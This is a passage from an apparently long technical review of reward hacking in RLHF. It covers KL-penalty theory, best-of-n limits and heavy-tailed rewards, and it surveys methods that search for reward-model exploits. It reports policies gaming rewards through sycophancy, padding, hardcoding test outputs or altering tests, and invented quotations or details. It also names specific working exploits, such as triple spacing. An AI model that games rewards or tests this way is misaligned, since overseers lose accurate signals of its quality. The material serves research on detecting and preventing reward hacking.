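where R(y) is the proxy reward, E is the average over the attacker's own responses, and β is the price of one nat in reward points. To find the best possible attacker, define

π\*(y) = π0(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

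R(y) = β · log[π\*(y) / π0(y)] + β · log Z.

Substituting this into J cancels the π0 terms and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on the attacker. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with π0 as the prior and the reward as evidence.

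For any two responses a and b, the odds at the optimum are

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [π0(a) / π0(b)] · exp([R(a) − R(b)] / β).

Every β points of extra reward multiply a response's odds by e, about 2.7. A kind of response with reward R and surprisal s therefore becomes more common than ordinary text that scores 0 when β falls below R/s, its reward per nat of surprisal.

### An example with three kinds of response

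Suppose π0 can write three kinds of response. Ordinary answers have a prior probability of almost 1 and a reward of 0. A fluent exploit has a prior of 10⁻³ and a reward of 5, and a family of gibberish strings has a prior of 10⁻³⁰ and a reward of 40. At β = 1 their weights before dividing by Z are 1, 10⁻³ · e⁵ = 0.148 and 10⁻³⁰ · e⁴⁰ = 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. The fluent exploit gets 0.148/1.148, or 13% of the probability. At β = 0.5 the exponents double, and the weights become 1, 22 and about 55,000.

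| β | Ordinary | Fluent exploit | Gibberish | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 13% | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ % | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 19% | 79% | 1.7% | 6.1 |
| 0.55 | 2.1% | 18% | 80% | 56 |
| 0.5 | 0.002% | 0.04% | 99.96% | 69 |

The two exploits are equally common when 35/β = 27 · log 10, or β ≈ 0.56. The fluent exploit is the most common kind of output only when β is between 0.56 and 0.72, the exploit's reward per nat. Above that range, the optimal attacker mostly writes ordinary answers, and below it, mostly gibberish. A developer cannot calculate this range in advance because it depends on the rewards and probabilities of exploits that nobody has found yet, and estimating such probabilities is a problem in itself.

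### What can the optimiser reach?

A real optimiser may never reach this optimum, where the attacker writes gibberish, because it learns only from responses that the attacker samples. In 59,000 responses, the average for a SimHack run, π0 would be expected to write the fluent exploit about 59 times and gibberish about 6 × 10⁻²⁶ times. If the attacker never samples gibberish, it chooses between the other two kinds of response. At β = 0.5 the best mixture of those is 96% fluent exploit, so the run would end with a readable exploit.

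So the fluency in such a run would come from the limits of sampling, not from the penalty. That fluency could be lost if training reached the gibberish in stages.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two training procedures that gave different results despite having the same optimum. The first makes the current policy the new reference model after each round and trains again with the same β. If every round converges, the optimum after i rounds is proportional to π0(y) · exp(i · R(y)/β). The second keeps the original reference model and uses a weight of β/i in round i, which gives the same optimum. Lowering the weight this way clearly improved on a fixed β, but resetting the reference model did better still. The researchers suggest that a reset keeps the policy close to the good region it found in the previous round.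 The formula therefore gives the optimum of the objective, but the responses the policy ends up writing also depend on how it is optimised.

### Best-of-n has a built-in limit

Best-of-n sampling also searches for high-reward text, but needs no training. It draws n responses from π0 and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The number of draws limits how far the result can move from π0.

Ranking all responses by reward shows how far best-of-n sampling moves from π0. Let u be the share of π0's output that a response matches or beats. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n · u^(n−1), and its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, this is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats.

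Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, although many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, the KL divergence from the original model never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, which corresponds to always choosing the better output. The expression, however, grows without limit. It is accurate when every response is so improbable that the n draws almost never include the same one twice, which is usually true of long answers but may not be true of one-word answers.

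Best-of-n also limits how probable each individual response can become. It can return a response only if one of the n draws produced it, so no response can become more than n times as probable as it was under π0. In the example, best-of-1,000 returns the fluent exploit 63% of the time, which is the chance of drawing it at least once. It returns gibberish with a probability of at most 10⁻²⁷, and raising the gibberish's reward from 40 to 4,000 would not change that limit. The penalty weight β sets no such limit, because its effect depends on the reward.

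Best-of-n also uses its KL divergence efficiently. If proxy rewards under π0 follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of π0 can raise the average reward by more than σ · √(2K). At 5.9 nats that limit is 3.4σ, and best-of-1,000 achieves about 3.2σ. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n outperformed KL-regularised reinforcement learning at the same divergence. However, best-of-n needs many more samples to find rare exploits. Reaching an exploit with a prior of 10⁻⁶ takes about a million draws per prompt, while a trained attacker can amplify the exploit after sampling it a few times.

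### Why can a small KL divergence hide a severe exploit?

A limit on the KL divergence caps how often the attacker can write improbable text. If a kind of response has a combined probability p under π0, an attacker within K nats of π0 can write it in at most a fraction (K + log 2)/log(1/p) of its responses. For K = 10 and p = 10⁻³⁰, this bound is 15%, and an attacker within 10 nats of π0 can still write gibberish that improbable in roughly one response out of seven.

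Whether the attacker gains from doing so depends on how fast the reward grows as responses become rarer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into a response's true utility and an error, and examines the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. A normal distribution is light-tailed. If the reward is heavy-tailed, Z in the formula above is infinite for every β, because Z is the average of exp(R/β) under π0. There is then no optimal attacker, and no penalty weight is large enough to stop the reward from growing.

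The proof constructs the problematic policies by choosing a high threshold t and making responses that score above t more common until their total probability is c/t. The relative frequencies of all other responses stay the same. The average reward rises by at least about c, because each of these rare responses scores above t. As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

Suppose a response from π0 scores above t with probability t⁻³. A policy that raises the share of responses scoring above 1,000 from 10⁻⁹ to 1% gains more than 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from π0 of about 0.15 nats. If it instead raises the share scoring above 1,000,000 from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, it still gains more than 10 points, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. This second policy behaves like π0 in all but one of every 100,000 responses, so its ordinary answers are no better than before. Kwa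 and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer who checked a few thousand responses would probably see none of the exploits.

If error and utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, the result reverses, and the utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The researchers acknowledge that the independence assumption is the weak point. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility but is large only for responses of middling quality. Selecting for ever higher proxy reward then selects those responses, and utility stops rising at about one standard deviation above average.

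Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. The other distributions looked approximately normal, including the one that matters most for training, Starling's scores for fluent text. The researchers also used a gradient-based token search to find high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for typical output, but the Llama model gave it a log-probability of −1,340. A policy that wrote it in 1% of responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead write only the best-scoring 1 in 630,000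 of its normal responses. The string gains about 0.0014 points of reward per nat, so the optimal attacker would prefer it to typical output only if β were below that value.

This is reassuring about those two models, but a sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about events with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and the researchers say a stronger search might find higher rewards. TOMPA later found much higher rewards in newer models, but its mapping bypasses normal text, so the result does not show how heavy the tail is under π0.

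Other measures of distance rule out the rare, extreme policies in the proof. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on responses that the attacker has made much more probable. The version of order 2 is

D₂(π‖π0) = log Σ π(y)² / π0(y).

The policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 11.5 nats, and the one at 0.0003 nats has 18.4. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the KL divergence but raises the order-2 divergence. If an attacker's order-2 divergence from π0 were limited to 10 nats, it could write the gibberish with the 10⁻³⁰ prior in at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ of its responses, compared with 15% under the KL limit. The researchers tested Rényi penalties with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token-space attacks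 on reward models. In both settings, higher-order penalties limited extreme rewards and kept proxy and gold reward in better agreement than a KL penalty did.

### Does the penalty improve gold reward?

The best-known test of the KL penalty is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which reports training runs with different penalty weights and a policy and reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between them. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, which the researchers compared to early stopping. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments, but warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings.

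The same experiments produced formulas for the gold reward in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The formula was d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n and d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. The researchers concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. A best-of-n attacker and a training run that are both 6 nats from π0 may therefore have exploited the reward model to very different degrees.

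Later work has partly confirmed these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence but requires more training steps, whereas the 2022 experiments found no such benefit. The disagreement may be due to training settings, as the 2022 warning would suggest.

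*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that, with a KL penalty, gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to its starting point, π0. A method that estimated which responses the reward model could judge reliably, and kept the policy among those, avoided over-optimisation at larger distances. A response can be close to π0 and still be unlike anything the reward model has learned to judge, which may explain why the KL penalty often disappoints. A KL limit on an attacker therefore does not exclude the fluent exploits a developer wants to find.

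How far a policy can usefully move also depends on the reward model's training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a simplified model, in which gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, to derive how this limit changes with M human comparisons. The largest useful KL divergence grows in proportion to log M, and the best achievable gain in gold reward grows with the square root of log M. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root curve explained 95% or more of the variation in peak gold reward in almost every setting. It held for both best-of-n and the optimal attacker's formula, approximated by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would only roughly double the useful divergence, because log 300,000 is about twice log 600. An attacker that goes well beyond the largest useful divergence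 will find exploits, but a training run that stops near it may find few of them.

### Agents need a limit on the states they visit

An agent acts over many steps, and each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one. A KL penalty on actions compares the policy's choices with π0's at every step, so it can stay small even when many small changes in behaviour add up to a large change in outcomes. If the penalty averages over steps, a policy that diverges from π0 by only 0.01 nats per step has diverged by 10 nats after 1,000 steps, which is enough to multiply the probability of some outcome by 22,000.

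In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a simulator of diabetes care to show that small changes in a policy's actions can lead to very different states. The policy doses insulin, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore limit divergence in the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state or state-action pair.

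They start from a proxy reward that has a correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as the case in which optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. Their main theorem puts a lower bound on the gain in true reward, with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

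Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. It equals the average ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, taken over the states and actions the new policy visits, minus one. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the subtracted term is 0.6. A proxy gain of 1.5 then guarantees a true gain of at least 1.1, while a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain. The theorem gives a developer a stronger assurance than a KL limit on actions, for which Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no comparable bound exists.

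Chi-squared divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. Each divergence is an average over the new policy's actions. An action that is 1,000 times as common as under the base policy enters the KL average as log 1,000, or about 6.9, and the chi-squared average as 999. The order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, so both rank policies in the same order of distance from the base policy.

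The experiments compared these penalties in simulators and in chatbot training. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using each method's best penalty weight. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose columns are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
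| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

Limiting only actions prevented the worst results in every environment but brought no real improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators, whereas limiting both visited states and actions (the occupancy measure) did. The comparison uses the best weight for each method, which a developer could not identify without the true reward, although the occupancy limits also worked over a wider range of weights. Occupancy limits are harder to apply because no formula gives the occupancy measure of a large policy. The researchers instead estimated the divergence from the output of a second network, trained to distinguish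 the new policy's states from the base policy's.

The chatbot column has no occupancy results because the two kinds of limit are the same there. A chatbot answering one prompt takes a single action, the whole response, which does not affect the next prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the limits to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations. A coding agent might cheat by editing a test file with commands that are individually normal. A limit on its commands could allow this, whereas a limit on the states it reaches would penalise the edit because test files rarely change under the base policy.

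An attacker meant to predict training should use the same limit as the training run. If the run penalises only divergence in actions, the policy can drift into unusual states through small steps, and an attacker with an occupancy limit would miss the resulting exploits.

### An attacker that copies training is a training run

An attacker that trains against the same reward model as the planned training run, with the same starting model, β and optimiser, is a copy of that run. It will find the same sort of exploits at the same point, so it is useful only as a trial run. To give a developer earlier or more reliable warning, the attacker has to differ from the planned run, and there are four main ways to do this.

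The attacker can train for more steps than the real run, which would show what happens if the real run continues past its planned end. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps would roughly quadruple the divergence.

A lower β makes rare exploits easier to see. Suppose a fluent exploit has a prior of 10⁻⁵ and a reward of 5. At β = 1 the optimal policy writes it in 0.15% of responses, which a reader of a few hundred samples would probably miss. At β = 0.5 the share is 18%. If the 2022 result holds and the penalty works like early stopping, lowering β mainly takes the attacker further along the path that the real run would follow. If the penalty also changes the path, as Lambert's account implies, the attacker will find some exploits that the real run would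 never favour. A low enough β can also make the optimal policy write gibberish, as in the example. Some developers train with no KL term, so they have no β to lower.

More random seeds help when exploits depend on chance. If an exploit appears in one training run out of ten, a single run will probably miss it, while 20 runs have an 88% chance of finding it at least once. Deng and colleagues found that changing only the order of the problems shifted the onset of cheating, so a single run without an exploit is weak evidence that the exploit is absent. Each extra seed requires another training run.

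The fourth change is to add an adversarial term to the reward by subtracting a second grader's score. This is useful because the proxy reward alone does not distinguish an exploit from an excellent answer with the same score. If the three-response example also includes an excellent answer with the same prior (10⁻³) and reward (5) as the fluent exploit, each makes up 11% of the optimal attacker's output at β = 1. If the second grader scores the excellent answer 5, the exploit −1 and ordinary text 0, subtracting its scores raises the exploit's share to 29% and lowers the excellent answer's to below 0.1%. The attacker now concentrates on responses where the two graders disagree, but it is optimising a reward that the real policy will not be trained on. It will also learn to write good answers that the second grader wrongly scores low, so a judge still has to check its outputs.

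## How do language models generate natural-looking exploits?

Perplexity and KL penalties help keep a search from ending in gibberish. Alternatively, a language model can write the candidates, so the text is fluent from the start and the difficulty is getting it to score higher than it should. Researchers have had a model guess what the reward model scores highly and rewrite answers to test the guess, used the reward to steer a model's choice of each token, and trained a model to exploit the reward. In each case, the text is natural by the standards of a particular model, which is often not the policy that a developer is about to train.

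### Guessing a bias and rewriting answers to test it

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) search for biases that can be described briefly, such as a preference for answers that end with "Hope this helps!". They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which belongs to the same family as the reward models that TOMPA attacked. Each search covers one topic, such as political opinions or Python debugging, and runs as follows.

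1. A language model writes user prompts on the topic. Six open models, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen-2.5-72B, answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that set the high-scoring ones apart. The researchers reverse the scores before showing them, so the model thinks it is looking for what makes an answer bad.
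3. For each proposed feature, a language model rewrites some of the sampled answers to include it. The instructions are to change as little as possible and to leave any mistakes in the original alone.
4. The reward model scores each rewrite and its original, and the search drops the features that gain the least reward.
5. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same pairs for the remaining features, and the search drops those whose rewrites the judge likes most.
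6. A language model writes four variations of each surviving feature, and the search goes back to step 3.

The search selects features by their reward gain and judge win rate. The reward gain is the average of r̂(x, y′) − r̂(x, y), where y is the original answer and y′ the rewrite. The judge win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the rewrite. A candidate exploit has a positive reward gain and a win rate below 50%. The search favours features on the frontier, meaning that no other feature has both a higher reward gain and a lower win rate. In the main runs, it started with 64 features per topic, kept 16 after each of the first four rounds and 10 after the fifth, and tested 320 features in all.

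Rewriting is not the only way to measure a bias. Wang and colleagues also define a version that needs no rewrites:

average of r̂(x, y) over answers with the feature − average of r̂(x, y) over answers without it,

with both averages taken over a model's own unedited answers. They did not use it because answers with the feature may be too rare to sample. For predicting training, though, this version has something in its favour. A policy learns from comparisons among its own answers, so if answers with headings score higher only because careful answers tend to have headings, training will still make headings more common.

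### Seventeen candidates, ten of them confirmed

A rewriter may change more than the feature it was asked to add, so Wang and colleagues repeated the final measurements with three rewriters, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and required the evidence to hold for at least two of them. For TikTok ideas, replacing short punchy lines with long bullet points raised the reward by 6.37 points with GPT-5 mini but only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two, so this feature failed the test on reward gain.

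The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. Ten were significant on both measures (p < 0.01 after correcting for the 17 features tested). The table gives the range across the three rewriters and the share of the original answers that already had the feature.

| Feature added to the answer | Topic | Already present | Reward gain | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Politics | 0.0% | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
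| Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | Politics | 0.4% | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36–41% |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.6% | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| Brief explanations of terms in brackets | AI consciousness | 5.5% | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
| Claim to learn continuously | AI consciousness | 10.2% | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | 6.0% | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
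| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | 16.5% | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
| Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | 33.1% | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9–36% |
| Checklist for reporting the behaviour | Unethical requests | 0.0% | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12–33% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | 5.5% | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

The uncited quotation is a clear exploit. When a user asked whether a newspaper had corrected a poll, the model originally answered that it could not provide information about specific articles. The rewrite kept this sentence and added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief named Jane Doe. Other features are more debatable. An answer that declines to endorse a conspiracy theory and then suggests professional help "if this is causing you distress" may be patronising, but some careful readers would prefer it.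 Whether such a feature counts as an exploit depends on the judge, which here is a single model.

The most serious result comes from a follow-up on hallucination, in which rewrites that added invented details gained 2.52 reward points on average, but the judge preferred them in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 points puts the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer the rewrite at about 93%.

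An ordinary model can also produce most of these features. Eight of the ten appeared in some of the sampled answers, at rates from 0.4% to 33%. If a policy wrote them at similar rates, a run of 59,000 responses, the average in SimHack, would produce each of the eight hundreds of times on prompts of the right kind.

### How a typo became triple spacing

Triple spacing started as a typo in one sampled answer, which the proposing model turned into a hypothesis. Variations on that hypothesis over later rounds led to "triple spaces between words". None of the sampled answers had this feature, and the judge almost always ruled against it. The reward model nevertheless scored the triple-spaced political answers more than a point higher with two of the three rewriters and exactly one point higher with the third.

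The effect of triple spacing depends strongly on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tested it on all 20 topics, the average gain was 2.37 points for conspiracy theories and 2.31 for questions about the model's consciousness, but it was negative on seven topics, including −2.20 for Python debugging and −3.68 for workplace emails. A policy trained on a mixture of prompts would have to learn to use triple spacing on some topics and avoid it on others.

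The model would also have to write a triple-spaced answer in the first place. The words of such an answer are ordinary, but a chat model hardly ever spaces them this way. The first few gaps would be very improbable, and later ones probably less so as the pattern repeats. Training could reach full triple spacing in stages if an answer with one or two triple spaces already scored a little higher, but the researchers measured only rewrites with the complete feature.

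The example shows a general weakness of using an instructed model to keep exploits natural. The model follows its instruction, even if that means producing text it would almost never write when answering the user. Its output is probable given the prompt and the instruction, but a policy in training sees only the prompt, so fluent wording does not guarantee that a policy would produce the exploit.

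### How much does the search miss?

To estimate how many biases the proposing step overlooks, Wang and colleagues planted biases toward three features that a program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They used the same model as both reward model and judge. They raised its reward score for every answer with the planted feature by a fixed amount and lowered its judge score by the same amount. They then added random noise to both scores to stand in for everything else that affects them.

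The proposing model often named the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. How often the feature appeared in the samples mattered much more. Detection worked best when many answers had the feature and many did not, and worse when nearly all or nearly none had it. The model looks for differences between sampled answers, so it cannot name a feature that none of them has. The researchers ran only ten trials per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

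The sampled answers come from six models in equal shares, which tightens this limit for anyone trying to predict one policy. If that policy uses a phrase in 10% of its answers and the other five models never use it, the phrase appears in only 1.7% of the mixture. The proposing step could then miss a pattern that training would quickly amplify in that policy.

Evolution is meant to reach the rarer features. Wang and colleagues compared three searches with the same budget of 320 features: five rounds with four variations of each survivor, three rounds with eight variations of each, and one round that tested all 320 and kept the best. They scored each search by adding up the reward gains of the features it found, with a discount for any feature that resembled a stronger one. The five-round search scored highest and the one-round search lowest. They ran each configuration only once, and only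 six topics yielded any features that passed validation, so they say firm conclusions would need more runs.

Wang and colleagues did not train a policy to test whether it would learn any of these biases. They acknowledge that it might not, because text with some of the features may be very unlike what the reference policy writes. Their results are strong evidence about the reward model but weaker evidence about training. The evidence about training is strongest for features already common in sampled answers, such as claiming to learn continuously.

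Rewriting can also help repair a reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses counterfactual answers to identify six possible reward-hacking mechanisms. GPT-4o then inserts one of these mechanisms into the rejected answer of a preference pair, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model trains on the resulting pairs. Since the preferred answer stays the same, the reward model learns not to favor a worse answer because of the added feature. This improved the scores of three reward models on two benchmarks of reward hacking and judge bias, and largely preserved their general accuracy.

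### Steering each token with the reward

A search can also use the reward while generating text, without needing a description of a bias. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) takes this approach with a method called REFORM. It counts a response as a failure if the response clearly belongs to one class, preferred or non-preferred, but the reward model scores it as if it belonged to the other. A harmful answer that outscores the preferred answer to the same prompt is a failure, and so is a good answer that scores below the rejected one.

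The first condition corresponds to low gold reward, and Pathmanathan and Huang try to satisfy it through their choice of generator. To get bad answers with high scores, they train a model on preference data with the labels flipped, so that it learns to write what people rejected. The reward model then steers this misaligned model:

1. At each position, the misaligned model supplies its k most probable next tokens.
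2. For each of these tokens, the reward model scores the unfinished answer with the token added.
3. The search picks the token with the highest value of r̂ + α · log π(token), where π is the misaligned model and α sets the weight on fluency.

Suppose the three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.01 and would give the unfinished answer scores of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.5. At α = 0.5 their totals are 0.74, 0.71 and 0.20, so the search picks the most probable token. At α = 0.1 the totals are 0.95, 1.26 and 2.04, so it picks the least probable one.

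The search penalizes each token's surprisal as it picks that token, so a long answer doesn't dilute the penalty for an odd passage the way it does under a perplexity penalty. Restricting the choice to the k most probable tokens can still let in very unlikely ones. Where the model gives one token nearly all the probability, even the second most probable may have a probability of one in ten thousand.

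Scoring unfinished answers is a shortcut, because reward models are trained on complete ones. Ideally, the search would use the average score over all the ways the answer might continue, but that would take too much computation at every token. Pathmanathan and Huang rely on earlier work that found the shortcut usable in practice. Its drawback is that the search will reject a token that lowers the score now, even if it would allow a much higher score twenty tokens later.

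To find good answers with low scores, the same procedure runs in reverse, with a model trained on the correct labels and the reward minimised. (The printed formula adds the fluency term here too, which would favour improbable tokens in a minimisation. The term presumably needs a minus sign.)

The experiments used Mistral 7B and two preference datasets on helpfulness and safety, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and PKU BeaverTails, with 512 test examples from each. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether each generated answer still belonged to its intended class, and GPT-2 perplexity served as the measure of readability. The baselines were random edits and prompts that asked a language model to change an answer along chosen attributes. REFORM was clearly better than the baselines at finding good answers that the reward model scored too low. It roughly matched them on bad answers with high scores,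 and its coverage fell.

The stronger result therefore concerns good answers with low scores, which matter less for exploitation. Training a policy to raise the score will steer it away from these answers, which may lower its quality somewhat, but it will also steer the policy toward bad answers with high scores. The misaligned generator may also limit the result's relevance, because text that is natural for a model trained to prefer harmful answers may be rare for a policy that starts from a well-behaved supervised model.

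Pathmanathan and Huang used the failures to repair the reward model. They generated variants for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently, kept those it misjudged, and retrained it with corrected labels. They tested the result against padded answers and against harmful words that were capitalised, repeated or misspelt. In the version published at ACL 2026, they report that robustness improved by 35–45% on average, including on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also trained policies against the repaired reward models and compared the policies' answers on readability, usefulness and diversity. Those comparisons show that the repair did no harm, but they don't test whether an ordinary policy would have written the failures that the search found.

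### Training a hacker from the supervised model

Adversarial Reward Auditing keeps its attacker closest to the planned policy. Its Hacker starts from the supervised model, the same starting point as the policy in ordinary training, and learns by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose. Beigi and colleagues train it to maximise

E[r̂(x, y) + λ_A · log A(x, y)] − β · KL(Hacker‖π0),

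where A(x, y) is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. A response that the Auditor considers 50% likely to be genuine loses 0.69 λ_A points, and one that it considers 1% likely to be genuine loses 4.6 λ_A. The researchers include the KL penalty to prevent degenerate text.

This objective would also reward an excellent answer, so the researchers can't label everything the Hacker writes as an exploit when they train the Auditor. They select examples with the score S = (1 − C) · G. G measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the answer people preferred, as a multiple of the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether, in the reward model's internal activations, the Hacker's response differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does.

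Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 3 and the Hacker's response 7, so that G = 2. If C = 0.9, the response differs from the rejected answer in much the same way as the preferred answer does, and S is 0.2. If C = 0.2, S is 1.6, and the response is a likely exploit.

Beigi and colleagues tested three known exploits: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), length bias (padding an answer) and code gaming (hardcoding the expected outputs or altering the tests). The supervised model showed these behaviours in 36.2%, 8.1% and 4.2% of cases. After training on all three tasks, the Hacker showed them in 68.9%, 78.1% and 59.7%. Exploits also spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only on code gaming was sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, and one trained only on sycophancy gamed 28.3% of the coding problems.

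The Hacker's rates of sycophancy and code gaming resemble those of ordinary training. The supervised rates are the same as those reported for Llama-2-7B in the main experiment, where ordinary PPO without an attacker reached 71.8% for sycophancy and 60.8% for code gaming. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only how often two broad, already known behaviors occur. It doesn't show whether the Hacker and the ordinary policy wrote similar responses, or whether the Hacker would find a kind of exploit that nobody had thought to measure.

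A second experiment gives indirect evidence about the match. The researchers retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses and then trained a new policy against it. They compared this approach with retraining on examples from Adv-RM, an attack that searches for responses on which several reward models disagree, and with their own defence, which multiplies each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate A. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

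| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on Adv-RM examples | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO with rewards reduced by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

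Retraining on the Hacker's exploits cut code gaming from 56.9% to 32.3% and helped more than retraining on the Adv-RM examples on all three measures, which suggests that the Hacker found at least some exploits that training reaches. Some of the improvement may come simply from having more training data, and the comparison with Adv-RM only partly controls for this. The policy still gamed nearly a third of the coding problems, so the Hacker's responses didn't cover everything that training could exploit. Beigi and colleagues say the gaming persists because retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around.

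They also compared the average scores that different detectors gave to 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high proxy rewards. The reward model could hardly separate the two groups (0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits). GPT-4, reading the text, did better at 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor did best at 0.89 and 0.21. A judge that only reads the text may therefore mistake some fluent exploits for good answers, and a search that relies on such a judge, as the one by Wang and colleagues does, would discard them. The Auditor needs access to the reward model's activations, which developers have for their own reward models but not for those behind a commercial interface.

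### Natural for which model?

The Hacker starts from the same model as the policy, so it avoids most of the mismatch between the generator and the policy. The other two methods use different models, and text that is natural for a strong general model may be unusual for the policy.

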